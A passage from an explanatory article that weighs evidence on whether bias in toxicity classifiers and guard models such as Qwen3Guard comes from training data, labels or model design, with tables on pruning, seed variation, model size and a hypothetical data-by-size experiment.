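| --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| BERT | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa | 16.0 | 0.3 |

The choice of model made a difference of nearly ten points with the original data but almost none with the swapped comments. Testing only the original data would therefore have made the choice of model seem much more important. Swapping was a less reliable fix for race, where RoBERTa's recall gap grew from 1.1 to 3.8 points.

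These results probably overstate how well the swapping method works. Elsafoury's team made the test comments with the same kind of swapping, and the swapped training set was more than twice as large as the original.

The paper's terms also obscure what it compared. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that "overamplification", which they describe as a model exaggerating small differences during training, has the greatest impact. But they measure it as the difference in the number of comments about each group, which is a property of the data, so their ranking mainly compares one imbalance in the data with another. They had no information about the annotators, so they could not test bias in the labels, which Zhou's results suggest is important for African American English.

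### The case for looking at design

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued in a 2021 essay that bias comes from a model's design as well as its data, because design choices affect which patterns the model keeps or loses. Developers also have a practical reason to look at design, since they often don't know which examples come from which group and so can't easily rebalance the data.

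Hooker's best-known evidence comes from *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, compared with 14% for blond people not labelled male. Deleting the 95% of weights that mattered least, a form of compression called pruning, lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but it raised the false positive rate by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for everyone else.

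Those percentages are relative to low starting points. The table converts them into error rates, in per cent.

| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Others, before | Others, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other hair called blond | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7 | 67.9 | 19.1 | 26.8 |

Men's false positive rate rose by half a percentage point but stayed below everyone else's. The rate of missed blond hair rose by more points for everyone else than for men. The largest disparity, a miss rate of 62.7% for men and 19.1% for everyone else, existed before any pruning. The obvious explanation is that blond men are rare in the data. The experiment shows that compression spreads new errors unevenly while overall accuracy hardly changes, but it is weaker evidence that compression consistently hurts the rarer group more.

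The result may not carry over to text. A dialect could be underrepresented in a moderation dataset, as blond men were in the photographs, but the useful signals in a sentence differ from those in a photograph. The effect also depends on the compression method. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, a common way to make language models cheaper to run, changed the usual answer on about 400 photographs, compared with 5,057 for pruning 95% of the weights. A developer can check a text classifier by scoring the same dialect posts before and after compression and comparing both kinds of error.

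### Same data, same network, different verdicts

Gomez and colleagues showed that a toxicity classifier's verdicts can change even when its data and architecture stay the same. They trained one model 40 times on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a published model. These versions' verdicts differed on 34% of test texts. Researchers call such differences between similarly accurate models *predictive multiplicity*.

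The team compares this to a judge flipping a coin in a third of cases, which overstates the problem. Two randomly chosen versions disagreed on only 8.4% of texts. On a typical disputed text, by the paper's estimate, about 14% of versions (roughly 5 of 35) disagreed with the rest, so most disputed texts had a clear majority verdict.

Eighteen versions of a model trained on Jigsaw data disagreed on 24% of texts. That figure can't be compared directly with 34%, because a larger set of versions is more likely to include one that disagrees with the rest. The disagreement rates for random pairs of versions can be compared, and they were closer, at 6.9% and 8.4%.

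For the models trained on Jigsaw data, the share of disputed texts was more than twice as high for racist speech as for speech attacking women or men. The share varied less between groups for the models trained on ToxiGen, which has about the same number of examples for each group. Gomez and colleagues suggest that balanced data may spread the disagreement more evenly.

The versions also disagreed about some texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so ambiguous posts can't explain all of the disagreement. These results show that a dataset doesn't fully determine a classifier's decisions, but they don't show that architecture does. They also complicate any comparison of two architectures, because two copies of a single design can disagree on 8% of posts.

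### Do larger guard models help?

The case for architecture seems stronger for guard models. In Sabadin and colleagues' eleven-language test, the larger Qwen3Guard was much better than the smaller one at separating implicit hate from harmless sentences, except in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

This is evidence about size only if the two models were trained on the same data. They probably shared the safety examples that the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes. But each started from a different pretrained model, and the developers of those pretrained models may have prepared the small and large ones differently.

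The version of PolyGuard in the test has 7 billion parameters and also starts from a Qwen model, but its developers used a different safety corpus. It matched the larger Qwen3Guard's average AUC in the nine better-served languages and did just as badly in Arabic and romanised Hindi. This suggests that the two safety corpora mattered less here than model size or something in the underlying Qwen models, possibly their pretraining text.

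The benefit of model size can also depend on the threshold. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports these average F1 scores for Qwen3Guard in a multilingual test, with "controversial" text counted as safe in loose mode and unsafe in strict mode.

| Mode | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 82.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Strict | 79.9 | 79.6 | 78.9 |

The largest model is 4.5 points better than the smallest in loose mode and one point worse in strict mode. Size does help strict mode on another benchmark, RTP-LX, where the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average F1 of 74.8% for the smallest model and 81.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version. The eleven-language test is better evidence that the larger model has learned a finer distinction, because it uses AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

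Size predicts little about performance across model families. In the *YuFeng-XGuard* test, Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, averages 63.3%, while its 8-billion-parameter predecessor averages 75.2%. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard scores higher than both. These models differ in training data, policies and design, so the ranking can't show which difference is responsible.

### What the labels ask a model to learn

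Sabadin and colleagues take a third position, that the problem is "not only a shortage of data" but also what the data is used for. Their evidence is that classifiers misread African American English even though it is a variety of English, the language with the most training data.

Even large English corpora may contain little African American English, but that doesn't explain the bias in the Davidson dataset. The dialect was over-represented there, and the resulting classifier still classified nearly all tweets in the dialect as offensive. More tweets with the same labels would have produced the same mistake. On this account, the bias still comes from the data, but from the labels instead of the text.

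Sabadin and colleagues go further and want the labels to describe what a message does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats". A strange adult might send this to a 13-year-old as part of grooming, while an older brother or sister might send it while planning a surprise present. Neither more examples nor a bigger network could separate the two messages from the text alone, because the words are identical. The classifier would need information about who sent the message and what came before it. Whether to provide that information is a design decision, so the example is also a problem for those who think the bias is in the data.

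The Polish results show that what the labels record can determine which of two classifiers looks better. Górski and colleagues compared Baszta with Sójka, a classifier of about the same size. Most of Baszta's training data is labelled for the presence of harmful language. On a cyberbullying benchmark, Baszta had the higher F1 (67% against 44%). On posts from the social network Wykop, labelled by whether moderators had banned them, Sójka had the higher F1 (75% against 67%). Baszta flagged 86% of the posts that moderators had allowed, many of which contained swearing and insults, while Sójka flagged 23%.

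By the moderators' standard, Baszta flags far too many posts, but many of the allowed posts it flagged may have contained harmful language. The two classifiers also differ in their pretrained models and training text, so labels may not explain the whole reversal. Górski's team thinks the main reason is that the labels measure different things, and a larger version of Baszta trained on the same labels would probably do no better on Wykop.

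### Testing both at once

To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, did this with five models and three Twitter datasets. They estimated each author's community from the tweet's dialect, then measured the gap in average false positive rate between the communities the classifier flagged most and those it flagged least. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest models.

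| Model | Davidson | Founta | SemEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network (5 to 18 million parameters) | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| BERT-large (340 million) | 12 | 15 | 26 |

Moving from the simple network to BERT-large widened the gap by about one point on two datasets and by seven on the third. Moving from Davidson's data to SemEval's widened it by 8 points for the simple network and 14 for BERT-large. The choice of dataset seems to matter more, but each model was tested on tweets from its own training dataset. SemEval's tweets may simply be harder to classify fairly. (For the simple network on Davidson's data, the most-flagged communities also included Asian authors, so that column is a less exact comparison.)

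Shrestha and Srinivasan then tried one data fix on every model. They took harmless tweets that the classifier had flagged, replaced words until a second classifier's output changed, and added the altered tweets to the training data as harmless examples. They counted an attempt as successful if it narrowed the gap by at least 4% of its size without raising false positives or lowering F1 by more than 5%. All 12 attempts on the simple network succeeded, compared with about 60% of those on BERT-large. They suggest that the larger model may have needed more of the altered tweets. Testing the fix on only one model would have given a misleading idea of how well it works.

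A smaller hypothetical experiment illustrates why these interactions matter. A developer trains a small model and a large model, each once on narrow data and once on broad data, and measures percentage recall for the worst-served group.

| | Narrow data | Broad data | Gain from broad data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Large model | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| Gain from size | 5 | 15 | |

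Broadening the training data and enlarging the model together add 30 points. If the developer broadens the data first, that adds 15 points and the larger model adds another 15, so each seems responsible for half the improvement. If the developer enlarges the model first, that adds 5 points and the broader data adds another 25, so the data seems responsible for five-sixths of the improvement.

The shares differ because 10 of the 30 points appear only when the developer makes both changes. Perhaps the small model can't represent some of the distinctions in the broad data, while the large model can represent them but can't learn them from narrow data that lacks them. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points to data and 10 to size, but this is just a convention for splitting those 10 points, and no single percentage describes how much of the bias is "in the data".

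The table can still help a developer decide what to change first. With the small model and narrow data, broadening the data adds 15 points and enlarging the model adds only 5, so the data should come first. Once the data is broad, enlarging the model adds another 15 points instead of 5.

A real version of this experiment would need many labelled posts. If the developer tested each of the four classifiers on a separate set of 100 harmful posts, the 10-point interaction would have a standard error of about 9 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 posts each, the standard error would be about 3 points. Testing all four on the same posts would usually reduce it further, because the classifiers would tend to misclassify the same posts.

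The developer should also train each version with several random seeds and set the thresholds so that all four have the same false positive rate for that group. Otherwise, a classifier could seem to protect the group better just because it flags more content overall.
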